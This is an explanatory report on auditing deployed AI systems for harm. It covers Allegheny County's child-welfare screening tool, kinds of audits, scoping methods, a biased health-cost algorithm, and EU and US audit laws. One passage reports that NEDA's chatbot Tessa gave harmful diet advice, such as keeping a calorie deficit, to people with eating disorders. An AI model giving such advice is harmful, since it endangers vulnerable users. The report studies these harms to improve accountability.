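# Audits of AI harm after deployment: what they can and cannot establish

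## What a harm audit is and what it is meant to show

A harm audit examines an artificial intelligence (AI) system already in use to find out whom it has harmed, how much and how. Regulators, hired consultants, academics, journalists and the organisations that run the systems carry out these audits. They examine systems such as hiring software, welfare screening, advertising, face analysis and general-purpose chatbots. The term "audit" has no settled meaning yet, and may refer to a statistical test of one output or an inspection of a whole organisation.

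### One system and four questions

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a predictive model in its child welfare office since August 2016. When someone reports that a child may be neglected, a call screener decides whether to send an investigator to the family. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool combines county records on everyone in the household, including earlier welfare referrals and jail and court data, and shows the screener a score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, the screener sees a "high risk" notice instead of a number, and the case goes to investigation unless a supervisor overrides this. According to the county's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, the contract to build the system went to a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. That team is the provider, the party that builds or sells a system, and the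 county is the deployer, the party that uses it on or for people.

An audit of such a system may try to answer four questions:

1. Did harm occur?
2. How much, and to whom?
3. Did the system cause it?
4. Who must answer for it?

A harm is a setback to the interests of a person or group caused by the design, deployment or use of an AI system. A needless investigation would count, and so would the continued neglect of a child whose case the screeners wrongly closed. Both are hard to identify from the files. The county's page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years", but the model predicts court-ordered removal from home. An auditor can treat a removal as a sign of earlier maltreatment or as an injury to the family in itself. *The Devil is in the Details*, an outside audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, also argues that the tool influences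 the agency decisions that lead to removals, so it partly shapes the record against which an auditor would check it.

On how the effects were spread, the ACLU found that the county's rules put 33% of Black households in the high-risk group, against 20% of other households. That is a large difference, but it doesn't answer the third question, whether the system caused a harm. To answer that, an auditor needs a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without the system or with a different one. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, used the screeners' earlier, unaided decisions as their comparison. Before the tool, referrals involving Black children were about 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation than those involving White children. They found that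 the tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points and the gap in removals within three months by 1.7 points. Two of the three researchers disclose that they built the tool.

Both results can be true, because a tool may label Black households high risk more often and still leave a smaller gap than the staff produced alone. A smaller gap does not necessarily mean less harm. Rittenhouse and colleagues' results suggest that the tool disproportionately added high-risk White families to those investigated, which helps the children if they were in danger and hurts the families if the children were safe. The researchers argue that the added investigations helped children, because cases that staff closed and that ended in foster care within six months became rarer for both groups.

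The case of Andrew and Lauren Hackney, whose baby daughter the county took into custody in 2021, raised the question of who is accountable. They asked their caseworker how to get her back and, according to their lawyer in the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, were told, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the tool's developers, told the magazine that "the tool is advisory only" and that staff weigh the score among many other things. However, Rittenhouse and colleagues write that caseworkers have no access to the score.

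### Audits and impact assessments

An impact assessment is a structured account of a system's likely or actual effects on people, usually written by or for the organisation that uses it. Policymakers often use the term interchangeably with "audit". *Examining the Black Box*, a report by the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body) and the charity DataKind UK, distinguishes four practices that the two terms cover.

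| Practice | When | Usual assessor | What the assessor examines | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | After deployment | Researchers, journalists, data scientists | One hypothesis about inputs and outputs, such as a difference by race | Social-science tests of discrimination |
| Regulatory inspection | After deployment, sometimes continuing | Regulators, compliance professionals | Whether the whole system complies with a law or norm | Financial audits |
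| Risk assessment | Before deployment, sometimes continuing | The system's creators or commissioners | Possible effects on society | Environmental and data protection assessments |
| Impact evaluation | After deployment | Researchers, policymakers | Actual effects on users or a population | Evaluations of public policy |

A harm audit can be a bias audit, an inspection or an impact evaluation, because all three examine a system in use. A bias audit needs a concrete hypothesis, and a finding that a system treats men and women alike leaves race, disability and everything else untested. An inspection is broader and includes the staff and procedures around the software, but the inspector needs legal powers or the organisation's cooperation. An impact evaluation comes closest to establishing causation, because it compares what happened to people with and without the system, and it usually requires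 records about those people. A risk assessment is a forecast, so it contains no evidence that anyone came to harm, but it can show a later auditor which harms the deployer expected.

### From paired applications to legal duties

The bias audit descends from field experiments on discrimination. Researchers sent pairs of testers who differed clearly in one trait, such as ethnicity, to the same landlord, or sent employers identical applications under different names, and counted the differences in treatment over many trials. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) traces audits of software to a 2014 proposal by Christian Sandvig and colleagues, who suggested reading a system's code or having real or simulated users query it. Outside researchers and journalists took up the idea, most famously in the Gender Shades tests of commercial face analysis. *Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed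 62 audits of public-facing systems, of which 29 concerned distortion, such as a search engine favouring certain news outlets, and 21 concerned discrimination. Bandy counted a behaviour as problematic if it caused or could cause harm, and much of this work establishes only the potential for harm. An audit that uses fictitious job applicants, for example, can show that software rejects them, but not that a real person lost a job.

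Legal duties have a different origin. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the algorithmic impact assessment to a 2018 proposal, based on environmental assessment, that an agency describe a system and its purpose before deploying it. In 2020, Canada's federal government made a version compulsory for its own automated decisions, using an online questionnaire whose result sets further requirements. New York City's law on hiring software has been in effect since July 2023, and Groves (2024), in *Code & conduct*, calls it the first legally mandated regime of algorithmic bias audits. European lawmakers have since required independent audits of the largest online platforms. They also included duties in the AI Act to monitor high-risk systems and report serious incidents, though the high-risk duties do not yet apply. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026)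 treats this kind of monitoring and reporting as the dominant blueprint for dealing with AI harms, and adds that researchers have rarely checked whether actual harms trigger the duties.

### Why testing before release cannot settle the matter

The tests developers run before release catch some failures before they hurt anyone. Even a perfect score on these tests would not answer the four questions, because the harm depends on things that do not exist until someone deploys the system.

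The rules that turn an output into an action are one of these. The ACLU gives the example of a family with three children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. The report to the hotline concerns the youngest, who has the lowest score. Under the county's rules the whole family is "high risk", because one child scores 18 and at least one is under 16. If the screener saw only the score of the child in the report, the family would appear low risk, even though the model and its accuracy would be the same. The county changed these rules several times. It also updated the model in November 2018 and again in January 2019, the second time because the available data had changed, so a test of the 2016 version provides little evidence about the families whom staff screened three years later.

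People also respond to a system in ways that its designers cannot measure in advance. For a period, a technical fault caused the Allegheny tool to show screeners some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. The screeners therefore reduced the fault's effect, but staff in an office with heavier caseloads or stricter supervisors might not have.

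Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, add causes that apply to AI systems generally: the population changes, users adapt their behaviour to the outputs, and people find uses that nobody intended. They also point out that a model is usually one part of a chain that includes data collection, other software and human decisions, and the other parts can fail even when the model performs as tested. Evidence on newer systems supports them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in a medical setting in which models that had done well on benchmarks still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than 300,000 real interactions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and patients ask questions outside that set.

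Auditors need to examine the system in use, but doing so brings its own problems. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring in 2025, and NIST (2026) reports that practitioners repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. People can also reach opposite verdicts from the same real-world records. In the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, the news organisation ProPublica found that the tool disproportionately mislabelled Black defendants as future offenders. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same chance of reoffending in each group. Vadlamani and colleagues observe that the two sides relied on the same underlying data but applied different standards.

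### Whom the auditor works for

Audits are usually classified by the auditor's relationship to the organisation being audited. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) bases its categories on contracts. In a first-party audit, an organisation examines its own system. In a second-party audit, a contractor examines it, as when Meta commissioned a civil rights audit of its platform, published in 2020. A third-party auditor has no contract with the organisation.

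Other writers define these parties differently. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) allows the second party to be a customer or a different team inside the same organisation. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) defines a third party as an ostensibly independent body engaged specifically for the audit, and places investigations by journalists and academics, however valuable, outside the conventional meaning of "audit". *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) counts those journalists as third-party auditors as long as the organisation did not hire them. The contractual test, with customers added to the second party, is the most useful of these for judging evidence because it shows who pays. Under a looser definition, a company can present its own consultant as an independent third party.

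Allegheny County has an example of each kind of audit, or nearly. The county contracted Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert of Stanford University to evaluate the tool's effects, which makes that evaluation a second-party audit. The ACLU had no contract and was a third party, although it depended on the county for its data. The work of Rittenhouse and colleagues is closest to a first-party audit, because two of them built the tool and still work with the county. Yet Allegheny County's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), a summary of its second commissioned evaluation, lists an earlier version of their work among "other independent studies".

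That label is wrong, though the findings may well be right. The county's commissioned evaluation also found that racial differences shrank, and a randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado had results in the same direction. But a reader who counts the studies as separate confirmations should know how many of their authors had a stake in the results.

### What an audit adds to accountability

An actor is accountable when it must explain its conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. Kun divides accountability into the body's powers to request information, discuss that information with the actor, and sanction the actor. The historical example is clause 61 of Magna Carta, which provided for 25 elected barons. Any four of them could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, with the threat of force if he refused. Kun holds that there is no accountability without a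 sanction, and that the sanction is meant to change what happens next, which for AI means improving the system.

In practice the actor has to be a person or an organisation, because software cannot pay damages or lose a contract, though Kun sometimes describes the AI itself as the actor. Often there are two candidates. In Allegheny the provider built the model, while the county and the developers together set the rules that turn its scores into recommendations. An audit that finds fault with "the tool" has not yet identified which of them should explain the fault.

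An audit supplies the information and can give the two sides something definite to discuss, but it carries no power to punish or to repair harm. Groves calls audits "a necessary, but not sufficient, method" for accountability, since developers might not respond to the results by reducing the harm, withdrawing the product or offering the people harmed redress such as correction or compensation.

The ACLU's experience closely fits this division. The county gave it the data it requested and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how much each fact about a family counts. The ACLU then wrote to the county in January and February 2023 to ask for comment on its findings, but had received none when it published. It had no power to make the county reply or change the tool.

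The Associated Press reported in Fortune (2023) that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department were examining the tool over possible discrimination against families with disabilities. The Hackneys' lawyer, who had filed a complaint on their behalf, told the ABA Journal that a formal investigation began that February; the department declined to comment. When the ABA Journal article appeared at the end of the year, the couple were still waiting for their daughter's return. The audits of the tool used pooled records of thousands of referrals and could not show whether the score had played any part in her removal.

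## Choosing which harms to look for

An auditor must choose which harms to look for before collecting data. This stage, called scoping, limits the rest of the audit because auditors rarely detect harms they did not set out to measure. Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who runs the audit firm ORCAA, has published a fairly explicit procedure for it. In *Auditing as Policy* (2023), a note for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, O'Neil compares scoping to designing an aircraft cockpit. The designer decides which dangers the pilot must watch for, which dials would show them, and which readings require a correction.

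### Scoping step by step

*Auditing Algorithmic Risk* (O'Neil, Appel and Tyner-Monroe, 2024) uses the case of the chatbot Tessa to illustrate a method called the Ethical Matrix. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, intended Tessa to replace its staffed helpline, which had run for over 20 years and served nearly 70,000 people in 2022. NEDA closed the helpline in May 2023. In the same month, it took Tessa off its website after screenshots on Instagram showed the chatbot giving harmful diet advice, such as to keep a "safe daily calorie deficit".

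The auditor first decides what to count as part of the system. This should usually include the model, the threshold that turns a score into an action, the staff who act on it and any appeal open to the person affected. For Tessa it should also include the closed helpline, because callers were increasingly in crisis and no longer had the helpline as an alternative. The possible harms also depend on what the system is used for. O'Neil gives the example of a risk score for type 2 diabetes, which a doctor could use to keep a patient well and an employer could use as a pretext not to hire. An audit of the doctor's use would reveal almost nothing about the employer's, even though the software is the same.

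Auditors then list the people affected, with separate entries for those who face different risks. Bad advice could harm visitors with an eating disorder more than other visitors. Some of the people affected never use the system. When the UK government used an algorithm to predict grades for cancelled school exams in 2020, 40% of students received lower grades than expected. Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) point out in *AHA!* that universities also struggled to adjust to unexpected numbers of admissions.

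The auditor then asks representatives of each group how the system could fail them and how it could help them. Each answer becomes a column of the matrix. The auditor grades each cell by how likely the harm is, how many people it would hurt and how badly. Red marks a grave harm or a breach of a hard constraint such as a law, yellow marks a lesser worry, and green means that the system serves the group well. The two failures in the Tessa sketch look like this:

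| Group | Tessa gives harmful diet advice | A public failure costs NEDA its users' trust |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors with an eating disorder | Red: the advice could deepen the disorder or trigger a relapse | Yellow: they may look elsewhere for advice |
| Other visitors | Yellow: they receive unsound advice | Yellow: they may look elsewhere for advice |
| NEDA | Yellow: it fails people it exists to help | Red: it could lose its standing |
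| X2AI, the provider | Yellow: its product harms users | Yellow: it would probably lose NEDA as a customer |
| Clinicians | Yellow: their patients could get worse | Yellow: they lose a resource for patients |

The matrix also has columns for benefits. Everyone wants accurate advice, but only NEDA gains from lower costs. Recording the benefits lets an auditor check that the new service works at least as well as the one it replaced. O'Neil and her two co-authors imagined the groups' concerns instead of interviewing anyone, and they did so after the failure became public. The sketch explains the method well but gives little support to their claim that such an audit could have prevented the failure.

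Software can lengthen the list of harms. Buçinca and colleagues built matrices for five uses of AI, including hiring and disease diagnosis, and wrote an unfinished story for each cell. They asked 98 crowd workers and GPT-3, an early language model, to complete the stories with the harm that followed. The workers and the model produced 4,113 examples, and their combined set was more varied than either set alone. Nine professionals who reviewed the results found harms they thought they would have missed, but warned that reading and sorting the list had become the hard part.

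Auditors have to be specific about each harm when they choose how to measure it. O'Neil describes a hiring tool that scores applicants from 1 to 100 and sorts them into three tiers, from which managers pick people to interview. An auditor worried about bias against women could compare average scores, the share of each sex in each tier, or the share invited to interview. These measures can give different results. A gap in scores may be too small to move anyone to a lower tier, and managers may choose mostly men even when the tiers are balanced. For the chatbot Tessa, *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* proposes a set of questions with known correct answers, and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful replies. Both show what the chatbot can say. To learn how many vulnerable people it had misled, an auditor would also need records of real conversations.

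Finally, the auditor sets the result that would call for action, preferably before seeing the data, so that nobody can decide afterwards that a bad result is tolerable. Colorado's draft rules for life insurers show how much judgement this takes. Insurers would have to compare approvals and prices across races, adjusting for the type of policy, the death benefit and the applicant's age, gender and tobacco use. A statistically significant difference of more than 5 percentage points would trigger further tests and possibly a remedy.

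Each factor an auditor controls for can make a disparity disappear from the results. US mortgage lenders use credit scores, which are lower on average for Black and Hispanic people. O'Neil, Appel and Tyner-Monroe point out that mortgage payments have long counted towards these scores, while rent payments began to count only in 2014, and only in some versions. An auditor who treats the score as a legitimate reason for refusing a loan will find less discrimination than one who does not. They rightly regard the choice between these approaches as a question of ethics and policy that statistics cannot settle.

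The procedure works best on a system with one use. O'Neil concedes that nobody can comprehensively audit ChatGPT or Facebook's news feed. She recommends picking high-stakes pairs of group and harm, such as teenagers and disordered eating, and dealing with them one at a time. A good audit result for a general-purpose chatbot therefore covers only the pairs chosen for the audit.

### Measures that stand in for harms

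*Algorithm Audits* (2025), a set of slides prepared for the California Assembly, describes a settlement between Meta and the US Justice Department that closely fits this procedure. The harm is the unequal display of housing advertisements by race and gender. The measure compares the people eligible to see an advertisement with those who saw it, and the targets tighten over time under an independent monitor. However, this does not measure the injury people care about, which is missing out on a home.

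Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, argue that assessments of all kinds have a gap between the impacts they measure and the harm people suffer. They describe an "impact" as a construct, a measurable stand-in for harm that the parties agree to use when they judge a project. An environmental assessment, for example, estimates how much a project would add to the pollutants in a river, not the illness or spoiled crops that follow. Constructed impacts are still real and can be good stand-ins, but people whose suffering they don't capture will find it hard to get a response.

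*Assembling Accountability*, a report from the US research institute Data & Society, applies the distinction to hiring. Different error rates for men and women would be the impact, and unfair exclusion from a job would be the harm. The report also describes harms that involve no error. Face recognition that identifies everyone correctly can still discourage people from attending a protest, and accuracy tests would not detect that effect.

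Metcalf and colleagues give the example of an assessment that Facebook commissioned in 2018 of its role in Myanmar. The consultants worked from the standard lists of human rights and reported "actual impact" on security, privacy and freedom of expression. According to Metcalf and colleagues, the consultants did not describe what had happened to people as a result of Facebook's decisions, or mention the refugee crisis in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. More diligence would not have helped, because the consultants had faithfully followed guidelines whose categories described abstract rights and left out the people who held them.

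Habit also narrows the range of harms that auditors look for. Researchers have developed many metrics for differences between the groups that US employment discrimination law protects, so auditors tend to find those differences. An assessor can check whether the list of harms is complete only by doing another assessment, which raises the same question. Metcalf and colleagues call this the "assessor's regress". They think it ends only when regulators, companies, independent investigators and affected people agree that the range of harms is adequate, since none of them has both the knowledge and the authority to decide alone.

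An auditor can stop adding to the list of harms once the parties agree on it, but their agreement does not make the list correct. A company and a regulator may settle on whatever the company already records. Metcalf and colleagues warn that those who suffer most are the least likely to appear in the measurements and have the least power over the process. As a modest safeguard, auditors can write down, beside each measure, the harm it is meant to detect and a way someone could suffer that harm while the measure looked normal.

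### A health care algorithm that predicted the wrong thing

US hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Places are expensive, so many organisations use commercial software to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had the risk scores, the data used to calculate them and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether to enrol them.

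At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, against 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, based on laboratory results and other clinical measurements.

The cause was the software's objective, which was to predict how much each patient would cost in the following year. It made this prediction from insurance claims, without any information on race, and the manufacturer treated the predicted cost as a sign of medical need. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were. The researchers attribute the difference in cost to barriers to care such as transport and time off work, and to discrimination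 and mistrust in dealings with doctors.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of this gap by simulating a selection without it. They replaced White patients above the 97th-percentile cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Many later accounts repeat these figures without describing the method. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents them as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. A real replacement would probably have achieved less, because software has to predict illness, whereas the simulation used the illness that patients turned out to have. Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only what each one predicted, and the share of Black patients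 in the highest-risk group still nearly doubled. It was 14.1% when the algorithm predicted total cost, 21.0% when it predicted avoidable cost from emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions.

The doctors corrected little of this, so an auditor would have been wrong to assume that human review would catch the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores.

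After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the test on about 3.7 million patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. An experimental version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the researchers published, they were still working with the company to bring the improvement into the product.

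The study measures who was selected, on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most. It does not show that anyone became sicker because they weren't given a place, so in Metcalf and colleagues' terms it measures an impact, which is a stand-in for the harm. But this stand-in is much closer to the harm than cost was.

### Which audits would have caught it

This software would have passed several common kinds of audit. An accuracy check, for example, would have compared predicted with actual costs, which matched for both races. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. The Society of Actuaries had also measured accuracy by how well costs were predicted when it evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one.

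An inspector who checked whether the software used race would have found that it did not. Paired tests that submitted identical medical claims under two different races would therefore have produced identical scores.

Even a comparison of selection rates by race, the usual basis of an impact ratio, would have been reassuring. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample and 17.7% of those automatically selected, so the software selected them at about 1.6 times the rate of White patients. An auditor who didn't know how much sicker the Black patients were would have thought the software seemed to favor them.

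The design that worked compared the scores with a separate measure of health. It required the scores, the patients' race and their later medical records, which an outsider could not have obtained without the hospital. It also required someone to ask what the score was supposed to represent. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every important audit to record who chose the system's objective, what alternatives they considered and why each stand-in represents the underlying goal. This would have revealed that cost was standing in for illness before anyone analysed patient data, though not the size of the error. The Ethical Matrix might also have led an auditor to the problem, since a patient asked how the programme could fail might well answer, "I'm ill and nobody offers me a place." The auditor would still have had to turn that answer into a measure of illness instead of accepting the manufacturer's measure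 of cost.

### What happens when organisations do the scoping

Companies that assess their own systems find it difficult to choose which harms to look for. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale*, Ashar, Ginena and colleagues (2024) studied 107 assessments by staff at a large audio-streaming platform and interviewed eight people involved. The staff had little trouble naming harms. They noted that one system made compilations only for artists with a minimum number of tracks, and that others could give less relevant recommendations to listeners in new markets, favour artists who were already popular, or cancel genuine subscriptions.

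The later steps were harder because teams lacked adequate measures of harm, baselines for comparison and thresholds for action. They also lacked time and engineers, and many postponed the work they had identified because other commitments came first. Teams whose software depended on another team's output could rarely make that team fix a problem, and some had inherited old systems that nobody fully understood.

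Ashar and colleagues report that the assessments led to formal projects that improved recommendations and search, better data for tracking the platform's effects, and less use of personal data. They give no figures for how much any harm decreased. The assessments relied on staff to imagine what listeners and artists might suffer, and the researchers list direct contact with people who had experienced harm as future work.

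Data & Society tried the opposite approach in San José, California. In July 2023 the city council told staff to test whether object detection could automate enforcing a 72-hour parking limit. The city mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle and gave the images to companies to train their software. The software's targets included potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people were living in. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes how Data & Society worked with the city's privacy office to ask residents about the pilot before any wider use. Many residents feared that the city would use the system to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing.

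While this was under way, The Guardian ran a front-page story describing the pilot as the first of its kind in the country. After a fierce public reaction, the city dropped the detection of encampments and lived-in vehicles and narrowed the project to road safety.

Young and Kneese credit the newspaper with forcing the change, although it raised many of the same concerns as the residents. Their account is more believable because they worked for the institute that ran the assessment and so had a reason to credit the assessment instead. The assessment does seem to have influenced what the city did next, because it had identified road safety as a priority for residents. City staff also told the institute that publishing the assessment earlier could have answered some of the article's concerns. Because this is a single city where both influences were present, we cannot tell what the assessment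 would have achieved alone.

The institute's other early pilots concerned a support service for survivors of gender-based violence in South Africa and a wellness company in San Francisco. In *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, Data & Society reports that participants raised risks such as retraumatising survivors and making users dependent on a chatbot, and concludes that technical audits alone would miss these risks. This conclusion comes from the people who developed the method, but it is plausible because both harms depend on how a person experiences the service. The institute also concludes that findings are influential when the press or a legal requirement backs them.

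### Whether affected people should choose

The main argument for involving affected communities is that they know things the auditor does not. They live with a system's consequences and have often worked out how to avoid some of them. They can also question its purpose, which the developers have usually settled before an audit begins.

*FairFare* (2025), a study of software for pooling drivers' data on ride-hailing work, repeats a common criticism of participatory audits, that participants seldom choose the topic or the method. Its researchers worked with a labour union in Colorado for 18 months to decide both.

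One objection to consultation is the time it takes. Even a modest one takes a good deal of time and money. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), written mainly for city staff, calls for two 90-minute sessions with each community organisation. The city also needs interpreters, an accessible room, childcare, gift cards for participants and a fee for the organisation. The result is a list of concerns, and the toolkit states that the process does not quantify the changes a system causes. In 2024 the institute's lab began to call its work "impact engagement", a more accurate term than the earlier "impact assessment" (*The Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, 2024).

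Another objection is that workshop participants may not represent the people affected. *Queering the Audits* (2026) reports on a 16-person workshop about harms to queer people. The participants all came from one conference and had technical backgrounds in AI. The paper acknowledges that the group was unrepresentative and that the worksheets may have steered different tables towards similar answers. These problems matter less for listing harms than for weighing them, because a single participant can identify a harm the auditor had overlooked, but 16 cannot show how common it is. An auditor can use a small, varied group to decide what to measure, then try to measure it using records that cover everyone.

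The objection that participants have no power to compel anyone is harder to answer. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, analysed 22 documents covering three US public systems, the Allegheny tool, a police surveillance programme in Detroit and Oakland's rules on surveillance technology. They argue that agencies record input that fits their forms, such as attendance and suggested improvements, and filter out demands not to use a system at all. In Detroit, a fully documented consultation changed nothing. Oakland did better because an ordinance gave residents a formal role in decisions to buy the technology, although the ordinance's own campaigners saw its exception for urgent circumstances as a way around it.

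Pandey and Saxena chose the three cases for their contrasts, so their study cannot show how often consultation fails. But their criticism does apply to the Ethical Matrix. Anyone who asks "How could this system fail for you?" is assuming that the system will exist. Someone who objects to any automated scoring of families has no obvious cell for that objection. *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* accepts that some uses of AI should not go ahead, but leaves the decision to the organisation's leaders and limits the auditor to locating and measuring problems.

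Participants have more influence when they have power independent of the organisation under audit. Pandey and Saxena point out that participatory design began partly in projects where trade unions could back an agreement with their own authority. Similarly, the Colorado union in *FairFare* was preparing two bills on ride-hailing and delivery work for the state's 2024 legislative session, so it could use the audit whether or not the companies cooperated.

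## Who must audit, who carries it out and what they may see

Few laws require anyone to check whether a deployed AI system has harmed people. Most duties legislators had created by December 2026 let an organisation assess itself or pick its own assessor, and some of the most important do not apply yet. Even New York City's law on hiring software, which requires an outside auditor, lets the company choose the auditor.

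### Duties in the European Union

Most duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. The category covers AI for hiring, education, policing, border control, credit and welfare benefits, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Four of the Act's articles matter most for harm after deployment.

| Article | Who acts | What the article provides |
|---|---|---|
| 27, fundamental-rights assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance | Before first use, they describe whom the system will affect, the likely harms, the human oversight and the arrangements for complaints, and notify the regulator |
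| 72, post-market monitoring | Providers | They collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use |
| 73, serious incidents | Providers | They report deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights |
| 85, complaints | Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act | They may complain to the national regulator |

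Article 27 requires only a forecast, and it leaves out most private employers, even though hiring software is high-risk.

Under Articles 72 and 73, the provider investigates its own product. It must report an incident as soon as it finds a causal link to the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. This works for failures that someone notices, but a family wrongly refused a benefit may not know that software played a part, and the provider may never hear of their case. Article 85 lets the family complain and requires the regulator to take the complaint into account, but it gives them no right to a remedy.

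The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed much of this in July 2026. According to the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), the technical standards, the guidance and the national authorities were late. The rules for uses such as hiring and welfare now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

The postponement covers Article 27 and the rules that define a high-risk system. Articles 72, 73 and 85 are in a different chapter, which still applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The monitoring and reporting duties apply to little so far, because they depend on the definition of a high-risk system, which is not yet in force. People can already complain, but only about breaches of the parts of the Act that apply, such as its bans on certain practices.

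The Omnibus also removed the European Commission's power to impose a standard monitoring plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. Providers will have some freedom to choose what they record, which will make it harder to compare the harm from competing products.

Outside bodies will rarely check compliance before a system goes on sale. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, providers assess their own compliance for all the listed high-risk uses except biometrics. Providers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need an outside certifier if they have not fully applied the official standards. The Commission may later extend outside certification to the other uses.

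The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already requires yearly audits. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay an independent organisation to check whether they comply with the Act, including its duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as damage to elections, children or fundamental rights. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to set out what it will change or justify leaving things as they are.

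These audits test compliance. An auditor can confirm that a video platform assessed the risk its recommendations pose to teenagers and took some measures to reduce it, but still not know whether fewer teenagers were harmed. *Outsider Oversight*, which examined the Act in draft, also objects that no auditor can cover a whole platform. It recommends narrow questions based on existing law, such as whether an advertising system breaks the rules against housing discrimination.

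### Duties in the United States

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. The governor's office called them first-in-the-nation safeguards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The laws regulate auditors but do not require companies to hire one. The enacted text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or deploy AI in the state.

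SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. The company being audited may pay the auditor at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone sues over harm from a system, an audit that followed the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

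AB 1405 creates a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered" audit without registering. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor and refer the matter to the Attorney General. Auditors must not seek a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would also have banned them from taking a job there for 12 months afterwards.

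Both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. An auditor could find all of these in order without looking at what happened to the people affected. The definition probably leaves journalists and academics free to publish bias tests without registering, because they seldom assess a company's controls.

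Accounts of SB 813 based on earlier drafts are out of date. One draft, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave developers with a certified system a presumption of reasonable care if someone sued them for injury or property damage. Passing an audit would have given developers partial protection against claims by the people harmed, but legislators dropped the provision. On 24 August they also removed a proposed state commission and state safety standards. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed those cuts but still called the bill premature. OpenAI supported both bills.

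Colorado went further in 2024, when it passed a law requiring deployers of high-risk AI to complete yearly impact assessments, but its legislature postponed the law in 2025 before it took effect. White House memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, gave federal agencies a year to adopt minimum practices for their own "high-impact" AI, including an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and a way for people to appeal. The memorandum does not bind companies, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive its requirements.

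A voluntary scheme such as California's depends on companies wanting an audit, and many do not. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a scan of the whole field, identified 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to AI auditing. It drew on interviews with 10 leading figures and 152 survey responses. Only 56 respondents had taken part in an audit, so the survey's percentages rest on small numbers. Nearly all of those 56 were in the United States or Europe.

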